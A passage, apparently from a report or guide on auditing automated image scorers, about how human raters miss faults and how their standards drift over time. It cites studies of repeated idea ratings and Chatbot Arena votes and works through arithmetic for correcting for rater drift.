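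People can also overlook faults. Someone who sees a portrait for a second or two may like the lighting and miss a sixth finger. If the scorer was trained on similarly quick judgements, a quick human test could miss the same faults as the scorer and show no gap where a careful viewer would find one.

Auditors can estimate how many faults raters miss by planting known faults in some images. If raters find 24 of 40 planted faults, they notice about 60%. If they report faults in 12% of the other images, the true rate is probably around 20%, provided that the real faults are about as hard to see as the planted ones. How closely raters should look depends on how the images will be used, since a faint artefact matters less in a picture that viewers scroll past than in one they hang on a wall.

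### Standards that change over time

A person may also rate the same thing differently later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate a set of research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea was the same both times, and the reliability of its ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first answer. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could have been chance.

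Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their system for selecting AI-generated ideas to match the ratings from the first round. The new selection appeared better, but the improvement vanished when they subtracted the change in the rating of an idea that was rated in both rounds. That change was itself uncertain, so the result is better evidence that studies should include a repeated item than it is of how much the ratings drifted.

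Votes on language models provide stronger evidence of drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The analysis used only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters, identified by network address, and controlling for prompt type barely reduced it.

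People's choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This favours side-by-side comparisons over absolute ratings for audits that run for many months.

Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs of other models that had not changed, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, but three models kept a clear upward trend and one a downward trend. The data can't show whether people demanded more or looked more closely.

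The study did not concern images, but a similar drift is plausible for them if, as Li and colleagues argue, people judge pictures against the best they have seen. The size of that drift is unknown, but it would be easy to measure by having people rate the same set of images in every round.

Suppose people rated the stored images 6.5 on average in the first round and 6.1 a year later. If a new optimised image scores 7.5 and people now rate it 6.0, about 0.4 of the 1.5-point gap comes from stricter standards, assuming people have become stricter by the same amount for all kinds of image. The other 1.1 points are the scorer's error by the standard of the first round. For anyone selling the pictures today, the full 1.5 points is the relevant gap, because customers judge by the current standard.
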